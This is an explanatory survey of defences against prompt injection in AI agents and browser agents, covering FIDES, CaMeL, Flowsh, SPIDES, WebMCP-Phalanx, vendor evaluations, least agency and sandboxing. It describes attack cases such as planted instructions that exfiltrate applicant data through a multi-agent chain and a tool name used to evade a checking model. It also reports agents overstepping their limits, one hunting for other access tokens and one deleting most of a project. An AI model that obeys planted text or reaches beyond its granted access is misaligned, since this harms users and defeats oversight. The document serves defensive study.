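Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe with current language models. They recommend building agents for narrower tasks and describe six design patterns, including Willison's use of two models and CaMeL's use of a program.

| Pattern | How it separates the parts | What an outsider can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Nothing, if the outside text arrives only in those results |
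| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any results | The arguments, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about the outsider's own document |
| Two models | The privileged model handles outside text only by reference | The values behind the references |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before any outside text arrives | The values that the program processes |
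| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's request before the model writes the final answer | The action chosen in response to the request |

Context minimisation protects against the person making the request. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the harness then deletes the request, so the instruction can't affect the quote.

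The patterns suit some tasks much better than others. An assistant that collects a month's invoices could use map-reduce, with one model per file that outputs only whether the file is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file would then be mistaken for an invoice, which its author could also achieve by sending a fake one. For a coding agent, which must read and run other people's files, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply only the two-model pattern.

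### Security and completed tasks

Most of these designs have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack environments. It also has 36 attacker goals, planted in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on it with GPT-4o. An agent with no defence carried out 152 attacks, compared with 21 for FIDES with its policy checks off and none with them on.

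Adding labels and the same policies to the undefended agent also stopped every attack, so FIDES's variables were not necessary for security. Their purpose is to let the agent complete more tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Environment | No defence | Labels and policies only | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
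| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES did worst relative to plain labels in the travel environment, where the policies already permitted most actions and GPT-4o struggled to use variables correctly. Using OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. Better models help less when the right action depends on outside text, as it does in over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks. Some banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

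The count of zero successful attacks against FIDES leaves out three that AgentDojo's own scoring recorded as successes. Costa and colleagues excluded them after inspecting them. Across all the defences they tested, the excluded cases included attacks that the policy had blocked, messages that it allowed, and attacks that only altered some text. The count therefore means that no attack broke the policies, but a false sentence in a summary may not break any of them.

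CaMeL's task completion rate depends heavily on how researchers run it. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* cites a rate of 77%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival system, ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter and completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for its own system. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded in that run.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons understate the value of labels, because the protected agents have to finish without help, whereas a real agent without labels would have to ask a person before every consequential action. They therefore measured the share of tasks each agent could finish without approval. With o3-mini, an agent without labels finished 24.3%, FIDES finished 50.1%, and their own system, Prudentia, finished 59.1%.

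Prudentia does better partly because the planner has access to the policies and can avoid opening a variable unnecessarily. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which changes its label from U to T. If an email lists ten jobs, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort, but a single decision now covers all ten actions, and a person who skims the email may endorse a planted instruction along with the jobs.

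### When one agent instructs another

A boundary around each agent may not protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents running on GPT-5.2, each protected by CaMeL without additional policies. A coordinating agent had to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A second agent read the database, and a third sent messages. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

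The attack was an agent version of second-order SQL injection. The first two agents kept the planted text away from their planners, but the coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent trusted the whole request because the coordinator was its user. Its planner read the planted instruction and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' data to the outsider.

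The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for labelled data that the receiving planner can't read. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the gap left by running CaMeL on each agent, but the job applicant case shows that the gap exists. Across five models, the protection reduced task completion less as the models became more capable.

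### Labels that spread too far

Careful labelling tends to mark everything as untrusted. If an agent reads one web page and then writes a report, the report is untrusted, and so is whatever another agent derives from it. Shell commands make this worse, because one line can start several programs that open hundreds of files. A harness that can't see what a command does has to treat the result as depending on everything the command could have read.

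Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, reduce this problem by watching what each command actually opens. Flowsh runs the command in a sandbox, records the files it opens and sends its network traffic through a proxy. The label of a command c is then

label(c) = label(context) ⊔ labels of files opened ⊔ labels of sites contacted

Flowsh holds file changes until the command ends and applies them only if the label permits it or the user approves. It has to check network requests before they are sent, since they can't be recalled.

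The labels still spread further than they need to. Flowsh counts a file as read if a program merely opens it, and a file opened at the end of a command affects the label of a file written at the beginning. Each website has a single label, so a company's own code on GitHub gets the same label as a stranger's.

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, running each three times. They also assumed that an attacker completely controlled the model's output once planted text reached it. With nobody available to approve actions, none of the 40 attacks succeeded. The agent completed all 18 ordinary runs that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. Even with a current model, Flowsh therefore still reduces task completion, almost entirely on tasks that mix outside text with private information.

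Approvals recovered much of the loss. With a simulated approver, the agent completed 45 of the 51 runs and asked for 1.2 approvals per completed task. Without labels, an agent that had to ask about every action it couldn't prove safe completed 49 runs but asked for 6.7 approvals per completed task. The simulated approver never made a mistake, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether real people decide better when Flowsh shows them what a command would change.

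### Influence without copying

Text can change what an agent does without appearing in the agent's output. Suppose a web page tells an agent to submit all its research to a certain address before continuing. If the agent complies, its message contains only the research, so searching the message for words from the page would find nothing.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks that tests whether software can trace such influence. In half of the scenarios, outside content reaches or affects a sink through copying, rewording, a change in the agent's decision, or memory. In the other half it does not, although some of these include both a source and a sink.

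Their own tool, NeuroTaint, examines an agent's records after a run. It first looks for outside content, copied or reworded, in the arguments of a sensitive call. If it finds none, it replaces the outside content with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms, while a baseline modelled on FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms.

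This comparison is a poor measure of how well FIDES protects an agent. FIDES raises false alarms by design, because it treats everything generated from an untrusted context as untrusted. The same rule should catch the web page that changed the agent's decision, since a planner that had read the page would have an untrusted context. The baseline also raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests a problem with how it was connected to them.

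The two tools also do different jobs. NeuroTaint can help an investigator find which web page caused a leak, but only after the data has leaked. It missed 6.5% of the flows, and its causal test relies on a model's judgement.

FIDES uses labels to track data that flows directly into a tool call, but an outsider who can watch which tools the agent uses may still learn something private from their order. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the agent has read something private.

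### Taint in memory

A label needs to persist after the conversation ends. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives an example. On Monday, a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice and remember its details, and the invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. If the agent's memory holds the account number without its label, the number looks like information the company already had.

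SPA stores each value in memory with its trust label. The planner receives only a description of what is in memory, such as an invoice from a certain supplier, and writes its whole plan from that. Software checks every data flow in the plan before any tool runs. The value itself is read from memory only during execution and is still labelled untrusted, so it can't be used as a payment account. Flowsh similarly stores each file's label with the file, so the label survives a restart.

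Girrens and Wang extended AgentDojo to tasks that span several requests. With SPA's label checks, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time, but the checks cut completed tasks from 62.5% to 35.3%. On the original benchmark, no attacks succeeded and completed tasks fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the loss came from plans that used outside data in actions requiring trusted data. SPA also ends a task after one bad step, because an attacker might exploit repeated attempts if the planner could revise a rejected plan.

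### Finding the sinks in existing code

Developers who add a boundary to an existing agent first need to know which operations can be reached by outside data. A list of dangerous functions isn't enough to tell them this. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) gives an example of three tools that contain the same function for running a command. One passes the agent's input straight to the function, another replaces the input with a fixed command, and the third checks the input against an allowlist.

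Cui's program, AgentSecGraph, traces these connections through source code without running it. Cui applied it to 67 public repositories and found 23,866 sensitive operations. The program found evidence that an agent's input or another relevant source could influence 41.15% of them, and signs of a possible safeguard for 12.88%.

Many of the remaining 87% may never receive outside data, and the program can miss safeguards, especially in JavaScript and TypeScript, so not all of them are unprotected. Cui examined 22 behaviours closely enough to reproduce them. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and existing safeguards made the other 20 safe under the conditions tested. The program is therefore more useful for deciding where to look than for estimating how many agents are vulnerable.

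### Errors that carry a trusted label

Now suppose the employee asks the assistant to pay the amount on a purchase order that the company's own staff wrote. The context, the account and the amount are all trusted, because no outsider contributed to them. The order is for €1,480, but the model writes €1,840. The payment still satisfies every rule about who could have influenced it.

The researchers who build these systems acknowledge this limit. Costa and colleagues note that models make mistakes even when all their data is trusted, and Kolluri and colleagues conclude that labels can replace human approval for security but not for every purpose. The harness can prevent some errors by passing the amount from the purchase order to the payment service as a stored value that no model can rewrite, but the model could still choose the wrong purchase order.

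Hiding outside text can encourage a mistake. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the untrusted transaction descriptions in variables but left the amounts visible. GPT-4o treated a large transaction as suspicious without opening its description, and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because the context was still trusted. Reading the description would have made the context untrusted, and the policy would have blocked the change.

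Confidentiality labels can limit the damage from some hallucinations because they restrict who may read a value, regardless of why the agent sends it. In the MIRAGE-Bench case, the agent sent Mark's password to Mike because it was wrong about which chat was open. If the password's label had allowed only Mark and the agent's user to read it, the rule for sending messages would have blocked the message.

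Many systems relax that rule, however. Flowsh's default policy lets data go to anyone if the context is trusted, on the assumption that the user intended it. This policy would have let the message through if the password and the conversation were both trusted. Kim and colleagues point out that developers can remove the exception, but that the agent would then need more approvals and finish fewer tasks alone.

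## How do browser agents keep web pages from using the user's authority?

A browser agent clicks, types and follows links on ordinary web pages as a person would. Google launched one, called auto browse, in Chrome on 28 January 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026), it can shop for users or compare prices on airline and hotel websites.

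Browser agents often work in the user's own browser, where the user may be logged in to a shop, a mailbox and a bank. Each site treats the agent's clicks as the user's. The agent also reads text that strangers have written on the pages it visits, so it can easily become a confused deputy.

### The separation between sites

Browsers have long had to display sites that don't trust each other. Their main protection is the same-origin policy, which generally stops a page from one origin reading or changing a page from another. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address. *Same Origin Policy*, from the web standards body W3C, gives the example of two pages on `example.com`, one over http and one over https. The browser treats them as separate origins because their schemes and ports differ.

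Without the same-origin policy, any malicious page could exploit the user's logins. PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* explains that when a page sends a request to another site, the browser attaches that site's cookies, including the one that keeps the user logged in. The reply may therefore contain private emails or messages, but the policy stops the page's scripts from reading it. Pages can still display images from other sites or embed another site's page in a frame.

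The same-origin policy doesn't restrict what the user does. A user can read a product name in one tab and type it into another. A browser agent can do the same, and text on the first site can influence what it types on the second. The second site then receives an ordinary request from the user's browser, with the user's cookies attached.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026. They describe an attacker's page that contains an instruction for the agent and embeds a frame from a site where the user is logged in. When the user asks for a summary, the agent reads both the page and the frame, then enters the summary into a form that sends it to the attacker. A script on the attacker's page could not have read the frame.

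They carried out this attack on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, in agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also read frames from other origins, so a successful prompt injection could have the same effect there. Brave, Edge, Firefox and Atlas outside agent mode appeared to give their agents no frame content, even from the same origin. The attack also requires the embedded site to allow framing and to have loose cookie settings. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that where an agent can read across origins, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection.

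Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. This could block the many useful tasks that move data between sites, and it would not stop attacks that stay within a single site.

### One page, many authors

On a shop's website, the operator writes the product names and prices, customers write reviews and sellers send messages, but all of this text has the same origin. An advertiser may supply a frame, which the browser isolates, or a script, which runs with the shop's origin when the shop loads it into its own page. Anthropic says that any web page, embedded document, advertisement or script may carry malicious instructions.

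*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 demonstration on Comet in which instructions in Reddit comments led the agent to leak data from the user's logged-in sessions. The paper also describes two cases from its own experiments with SOPGuard, a defence that asks for approval when an agent sends data from one origin to another.

In one case, the user wanted to know whether a discount on a speaker was genuine. The agent had to take the product name from a deals website and look up the regular price on another site. This was harmless, but SOPGuard requested approval in all 25 runs. In the other case, a direct message on a social network contained an instruction to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. SOPGuard did not request approval because the address never left the social network's origin, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs.

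### Chrome's reviewing model and origin sets

Google assumes that web content can mislead the model that plans an agent's actions. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the checks that Google's engineers built around this model.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the planner proposes and approves it only if it serves the user's request. The critic sees metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content, so an attacker can't address it directly from a page. If it rejects an action, it gives the planner feedback, and after repeated failures the planner can return control to the user. The design was partly inspired by the two-model pattern and CaMeL, but CaMeL enforces its policies in code, while the critic relies on a model's judgement. The planner reads the page before proposing an action, so the page's author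 can still influence what the critic reviews.

Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use for each task. The design has a set R of origins the agent may read and a set W, contained in R, of origins where it may also click and type. Through the agent, data can move from origin a to origin b only if

a ∈ R and b ∈ W

The browser withholds frames from origins outside R, so the model never receives them. Before the planner visits a new origin, a gate checks whether the site is relevant to the task. The gate is a variant of the critic and doesn't receive untrusted web content either. It also checks the destination when a page moves to a new origin by itself. A model could put private data into a web address, so ordinary code restricts model-generated addresses to known, public ones.

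Google's first version tracked only W, which limited where the agent could act but not what it could read. This may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome with Gemini read frames from other origins. They also say it is unclear how the gate determines relevance and how well that judgement withstands malicious input.

Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites and before it signs in with Google's password manager. Ordinary code checks the sites against a list, and the model has no direct access to the stored passwords. Parker writes only that the agent "will try to" pause before a purchase, a payment or a message, since pausing depends on recognising that the action is consequential. A classifier also checks each page for prompt injections and can block actions based on what it finds.

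*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the same main protections and some additions. Chrome's browsing history now marks pages that the agent opened in the background as agent actions. Companies can apply their data-loss rules to agents, and an agent can't export data that the employee using it isn't allowed to export. The update does not mention whether Chrome now tracks R as well as W, and neither of Google's accounts gives an attack success rate.

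### Buying a desk lamp

Suppose a user asks for the desk lamp with the best rating on `lampreviews.example`, bought from `homeshop.example` for no more than €60. Under Chrome's full design, the task might run like this:

1. The planner proposes both sites. The gate lets the agent read the review site, and read and act on the shop's site.
2. The planner reads the ratings. Chrome withholds an advertisement in a frame from a third site.
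3. The planner finds the lamp in the shop and proposes clicking "Add to basket". The critic approves because this fits the request.
4. At checkout, the agent pauses so that the user can complete the purchase.

Now suppose a comment on the review site contains an instruction to open the user's mailbox and copy an email. If the planner follows it, the gate should reject the request to open the mailbox because buying a lamp doesn't require it. The agent also couldn't post the user's delivery address on the review site because it has read-only access there.

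Whoever wrote the comment could still do harm within the permitted sites, for example by using a fake rating to make the agent choose a poor lamp. Adding that lamp to the basket would fit the request just as well, so the critic would have no grounds to block it, and the user would see a lamp under €60 at checkout.

A planted instruction could also make the agent post the user's address as a public question about the lamp. The address and the question form are both on the shop's site, so the origin sets allow the post. The critic or a confirmation request may stop it, but both depend on a model judging the action correctly. If the task involved more writable sites, the agent could send data from any readable site to any of them.

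### Labels inside the page

SPIDES, published in October 2026, replaces much of this judgement with rules based on labels like those in FIDES. Such labels are hard to apply to web pages because a page's origin doesn't distinguish the shop's price from a customer's review, and the same click tool can open a link or delete an account.

Zverev and colleagues assume that the user, the browser, the harness and the model's provider are trustworthy. They also assume that the user keeps a list of trusted sites and has accounts only on those. The attacker can run a website, post text on a trusted site, or control a frame embedded in a trusted site. The threat model excludes attacks on the browser or website itself, such as cross-site scripting.

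As in the Flowsh tests, the adversary chooses the model's response whenever its input contains untrusted content, but the harness still checks every action. A defence that works under this assumption doesn't depend on how well a particular model resists prompt injection.

Operators of trusted sites label parts of their pages with two HTML attributes, one for integrity (whether the content is trusted) and one for who may read it. On an example page selling earbuds, the £79 price is trusted and public, a customer's review is untrusted, and only the user and the shop may read the last digits of a saved card. An unlabeled element inherits its label from the element around it, or counts as trusted and public if there is none to inherit. Everything on a site outside the user's list of trusted sites is untrusted, whatever labels the site supplies.

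Like FIDES, SPIDES hides a value in a variable if showing it would restrict the context further. With I for integrity and R for permitted readers, this happens when

I(context) = T and I(element) = U, or R(context) ⊄ R(element)

The agent initially sees the price but not the review or the card digits. If it reveals either hidden value, its context takes on that value's restrictions.

Two conditions determine which actions the agent can take without approval. An action is *uninfluenced* if neither the context nor the action's arguments contain untrusted data. It is a *permitted flow* if the receiving site is allowed to read all the data that the action could send.

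| Action | Condition for acting without approval |
|---|---|
| Read a page | None |
| Click, navigate or submit a form on a trusted site | Uninfluenced |
| Click, navigate or submit a form on any other site | Uninfluenced or a permitted flow |
| Type or fill in a form on any site without submitting it | Uninfluenced or a permitted flow |
| Run code in the browser | Always blocked |

The strictest condition applies to clicks on trusted sites because the user may be logged in there. Typing can send data before anyone submits the form, but SPIDES assumes that filling in a field won't by itself cause a site to place an order or take a similar action.

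In the direct-message attack, the agent could type the recovery address into the profile because both belonged to the same site. SPIDES then blocked the click on "Save changes" because the malicious message had made the context untrusted. It stopped the attack in all 25 runs. In the speaker task, it required no approval in 21 of 25 runs.

For the desk lamp, the agent would have to reveal the ratings, so it would need the user's approval to add the lamp to the basket. A fake rating alone could no longer get a lamp into the basket. But the user would be asked to approve an ordinary lamp and might have no way to tell that the rating was fake.

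Like Flowsh's default policy, SPIDES lets an uninfluenced agent send private data to any site, so it wouldn't stop an agent that confuses two shops from typing the user's address into the wrong shop's form.

### How SPIDES performed

Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 connected websites, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. Twenty-two of the tasks require data to move between sites. Fifty of the attacks plant instructions, and the other six falsify data that the agent needs for its task. When a planted instruction reached the main model, the test harness replaced the model's choice with the attacker's actions. In the false-data attacks, the harness ran the model's own response.

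The researchers ran every test five times. The percentages below combine their separate results for different kinds of tasks and attacks.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SPIDES | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, SOPGuard | Attacks succeeding, SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1 | 86.1 | 95.7 | 57.9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2 | 77.1 | 95.0 | 58.2 | 0 |
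| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2 | 67.1 | 57.5 | 53.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 71.8 | 65.7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9 | 82.1 | 92.5 | 73.2 | 0 |

The attack rates without a defence are weak evidence of how well these models resist prompt injection, because the test mostly assumed that they wouldn't resist it. Claude Opus 5.5 completed more tasks with SPIDES partly because SPIDES hid some files containing passwords or phishing messages from the main model. Without SPIDES, the provider's safety filters had blocked responses to such files.

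The results for UCM, an earlier defence, show why labels need to follow a quarantined model's answers. UCM hides untrusted text but lets the quarantined model return a number or a choice from a list without a label. It stopped every planted instruction, but attacks using false data succeeded in 43% to 63% of trials, depending on the model. An extended version that kept the answers hidden also stopped these attacks, but completed fewer tasks than SPIDES.

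SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The simulated user approved every request during ordinary tasks and could recognise attacks, but real people may approve requests out of habit. Model costs per task roughly doubled, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42.

The main obstacle to using SPIDES is labelling the pages. The researchers labelled MicroNet themselves, but on the open web the operator of every trusted site would have to label its pages and keep the labels correct as the pages change. Zverev and colleagues compare this work to providing accessibility information. If an operator marks reviews as trusted, SPIDES no longer protects against planted reviews. SPIDES also treats private data on a site as public if the user leaves that site off their list.

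### Tools that pages offer to agents

WebMCP, a standard being developed at the W3C, lets web pages offer tools that agents can call. A shop could offer a checkout tool, for example, so that an agent doesn't have to find and click the right buttons. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) examined the June 2026 draft of the standard in *WebMCP-Phalanx*.

The same-origin policy doesn't protect these tools from advertising and analytics scripts, which can share an origin with the shop's own code. The draft's list of tools doesn't identify who registered each one, so a malicious advertising script could remove the checkout tool or replace it with its own.

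WebMCP-Phalanx gives a script an unforgeable credential when the script registers a tool, and accepts later changes to that tool only from a script that presents the credential. Attempts to overwrite or remove another script's tool succeeded in all 20 trials without this protection and in none with it.

The credential proves that a change to a tool comes from whoever registered it, but not that the shop registered it. The advertising script gets an equally valid credential for any tool it registers, so if it registers the name `checkout` first, it controls that tool. Lee and colleagues conclude that browsers would need to identify individual scripts, and sites would need to declare which ones they trust. A site could also lose the protection by leaking its credential or by offering a function that removes tools on request, which would make its own code a confused deputy.

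Ownership also doesn't make a tool's text safe. The researchers planted instructions in tool descriptions and in the results that tools returned, and ran 80 trials of each. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Instruction in description | Instruction in result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 42 |
| Trust labels only | 71 | 38 |
| Labels and a quarantined model that checks the text | 0 | 2 |

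Trust labels barely helped because the malicious tools had valid credentials. In the last two successful attacks, the agent chose a tool because its name suited the task and called it before the quarantined model had finished checking. An attacker who knew the checking model's prompt and could see which attempts worked did much better, getting 15 of 16 planted descriptions past the check by moving the instruction into the tool's name. This usually took one rewrite. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend blocking all calls until the system has checked every tool's name and description, but they haven't tested this.

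Removing a malicious tool doesn't remove what it has already added to the context. In one test, a tool on one page returned an instruction to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to another page. Deleting the tool at that point reduced the attack's success rate only from 80% to 70%. The rate fell to zero when the system also stopped treating the tool's earlier output as trusted. All these tests used JavaScript that imitated the proposed browser features, so they don't show how a modified browser would perform.

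### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes how OpenAI looks for attacks on its browser agent. It trained a language model to write malicious text for the agent to read, test it on a simulated agent, and revise it using that agent's reasoning and actions. In one successful attack, an agent was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply, but an email made it send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist such attacks.

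OpenAI gives no success rates and says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It recommends using Atlas while logged out of websites unless the task requires a login. Staying logged out removes authority that a malicious page could otherwise exploit, whatever the model does.

Anthropic does publish rates, but its tests have changed over time. In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic reported that 23.6% of attacks succeeded without safeguards, across 123 test cases. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from August 2026, reports that no attack in its original evaluation succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without extra safeguards. The company therefore replaced it with stronger attacks from professional testers. These are the success rates for attacks that reached the model:

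| Model | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None beyond the model's training | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Those available in November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | None beyond the model's training | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Current probes and action classifier | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Current probes and action classifier | 0.3% |

The newer model resisted far more attacks on its own, while the 2025 safeguards had added little to Opus 4.5's resistance. The current probes scan web content and warn Claude about likely injections. The classifier checks proposed actions against the user's request and blocks those that don't match. These safeguards now let Claude act in the browser without asking the user to approve every step.

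Unlike Chrome's critic, the classifier can see the latest screenshot, according to Anthropic's user guidance. The screenshot may help it detect that the agent is about to buy the wrong lamp, but may also expose it to text planted on the page.

A rate of zero applies only to the attacks in the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that none succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. Even if those were a random sample of all possible attacks, the result would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a true rate above

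1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

Real attackers also don't choose at random, and they can keep trying. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts.

Outside researchers can find attacks that vendors have missed. In June 2026, the security company LayerX got all six AI browser tools it tested to leak sensitive data by presenting the request as part of a game. Most of the vendors had not fixed the problem when Horne (2026) reported the results in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*.

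## What limits the damage when a bad output gets through?

If a call to pay €1,840 passes every check, the company's loss depends on how much the assistant is allowed to pay and whether anyone can reverse the payment. A spending cap and a way to reverse payments limit the loss whether the model invented the amount or an attacker planted it. According to ReversingLabs, the core recommendation of OWASP's 2026 list is to design the surrounding system so that nothing critical breaks when someone manipulates the model, instead of trying to build a model that nobody can manipulate.

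### Excessive agency

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes excessive functions, permissions and autonomy, and the invoice assistant could have all three. Its email tool might be able to delete messages, which the task doesn't require. Its database account might be able to edit the supplier file, although it only needs to look up accounts. The assistant might also be able to pay any amount without anyone else's approval.

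Removing one unnecessary ability, permission or freedom to act without approval is sometimes enough. In OWASP's example, an assistant meant only to summarise email uses a plugin that can also send it, and a malicious message makes the assistant forward private information. A plugin that only reads mail would prevent this, as would a read-only login or a rule that the user must press "send". OWASP also advises developers to enforce permissions in the receiving system instead of letting the model decide which actions are allowed.

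Giving a program only the access it needs is an old security principle called least privilege. OWASP's list for agents adds "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) describes as granting the minimum autonomy that safe, bounded tasks require. An assistant that pays suppliers every night by itself has more agency than one with the same payment permission that prepares payments for an employee to release.

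### What each limit leaves open

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Which records and functions the agent can reach | Mistakes within that reach |
| Short-lived credentials | How long a leaked credential works | Anything the agent does before it expires |
| Read-only access | Changes and deletions | Leaks and false reports |
| Separate test and production systems | Damage during development | Faulty code that the company later puts into production |
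| Spending caps | The total loss | Wrong payments below the cap |
| Sandbox | Which files and network addresses commands can reach | Damage to permitted files, leaks to permitted hosts and mistaken but permitted payments |
| Dry run | Effects that a reviewer spots in the preview | Effects that the preview omits or the reviewer overlooks |
| Delayed commit | Harm that someone notices in time | Harm that nobody notices |
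| Backup beyond the agent's reach | Permanent loss of data | Leaks, payments and work done since the last copy |

A narrow credential gives little protection if the agent can find a broader one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings files for other access tokens. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the web version of Claude Code keeps such credentials outside the sandbox and gives the agent only a limited credential for a proxy. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is sending code to the permitted branch before attaching the real token, but the agent can still send bad code to that branch.

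Test and production systems need different credentials because an agent may mistake one for the other. Anthropic's examples of honest mistakes include treating a shared resource as a test resource. Such a mistake can't damage live data if the test credentials don't work in production, a barrier the Replit agent didn't have.

A cap on each payment doesn't limit how many payments an agent makes. Suppose each payment can be at most m, the agent can make r payments an hour, someone notices the problem after t hours, and the total budget is B. Then

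loss ≤ min(B, m × r × t)

If the agent can make five payments an hour of up to €2,000 each, and nobody notices a problem for three hours, the company could lose €30,000. A daily budget of €6,000 would cap the loss at that amount. Computing costs need similar limits. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request can trigger dozens or hundreds of operations. Cohen recommended budgets for each user and session, limits on steps and tool calls, and automatic cut-offs for abnormal use.

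### Sandboxes

Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only inside the current folder and reach the internet only through a proxy that checks the destination. The operating system applies the file limits to every program a command starts. Anthropic argues that the sandbox needs both kinds of limit, because without network limits an agent could send out the user's access keys, and without file limits it could change system files and escape the sandbox.

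Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent can still use permitted network access to leak anything it can read, and can still alter a project folder it is allowed to write to. As in Codex, tools that the user attaches run outside the built-in sandbox, so the sandbox's limits do not apply to a €1,840 payment made through one of them.

A sandbox can also be too strict. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. In 41 of them, a poorly fitting sandbox contributed to the problem. Some sandboxes blocked tests and builds, and the harness then offered to rerun the command without protection. Repeated offers encourage users to turn the sandbox off. Users may also turn off other restrictions that get in their way. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its delete protection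 so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### Undoing a mistake

Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could determine the outcome, 40% involved data that nobody could fully recover. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. These shares may overstate the usual damage, since people have more reason to report a serious loss than a minor one.

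Programmers often rely on Git, which records earlier versions of a project. But Git normally stores this history in a folder inside the project, where the agent can delete it. It also doesn't track files outside the project, which accounted for 42% of the harm in the study. A safer backup uses a login the agent doesn't have and keeps old versions for some time. In 10% of cases where the researchers knew when the user found out, the user noticed the damage only later. By then, a backup that keeps only the latest copy might contain the damaged files.

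A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. For example, `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete. Many programs have no such option, and the files may change between the preview and the real run.

YoloFS, a file system by Zhong and colleagues, lets an agent's commands run but holds their file changes in a separate area. The agent can inspect the effects of each command and go back to an earlier state, but only the user can commit the changes to the real files. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents detected and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes appeared to fit the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS and needed less input from the user.

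Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS asks for permission before the agent opens sensitive files. YoloFS also can't recall an email or a payment, but a company could hold payments itself, for instance until five o'clock, so that an employee can cancel any that look wrong. The delay would stop the €1,840 payment only if someone compared it with the invoice before then.

### Two rules on combining permissions

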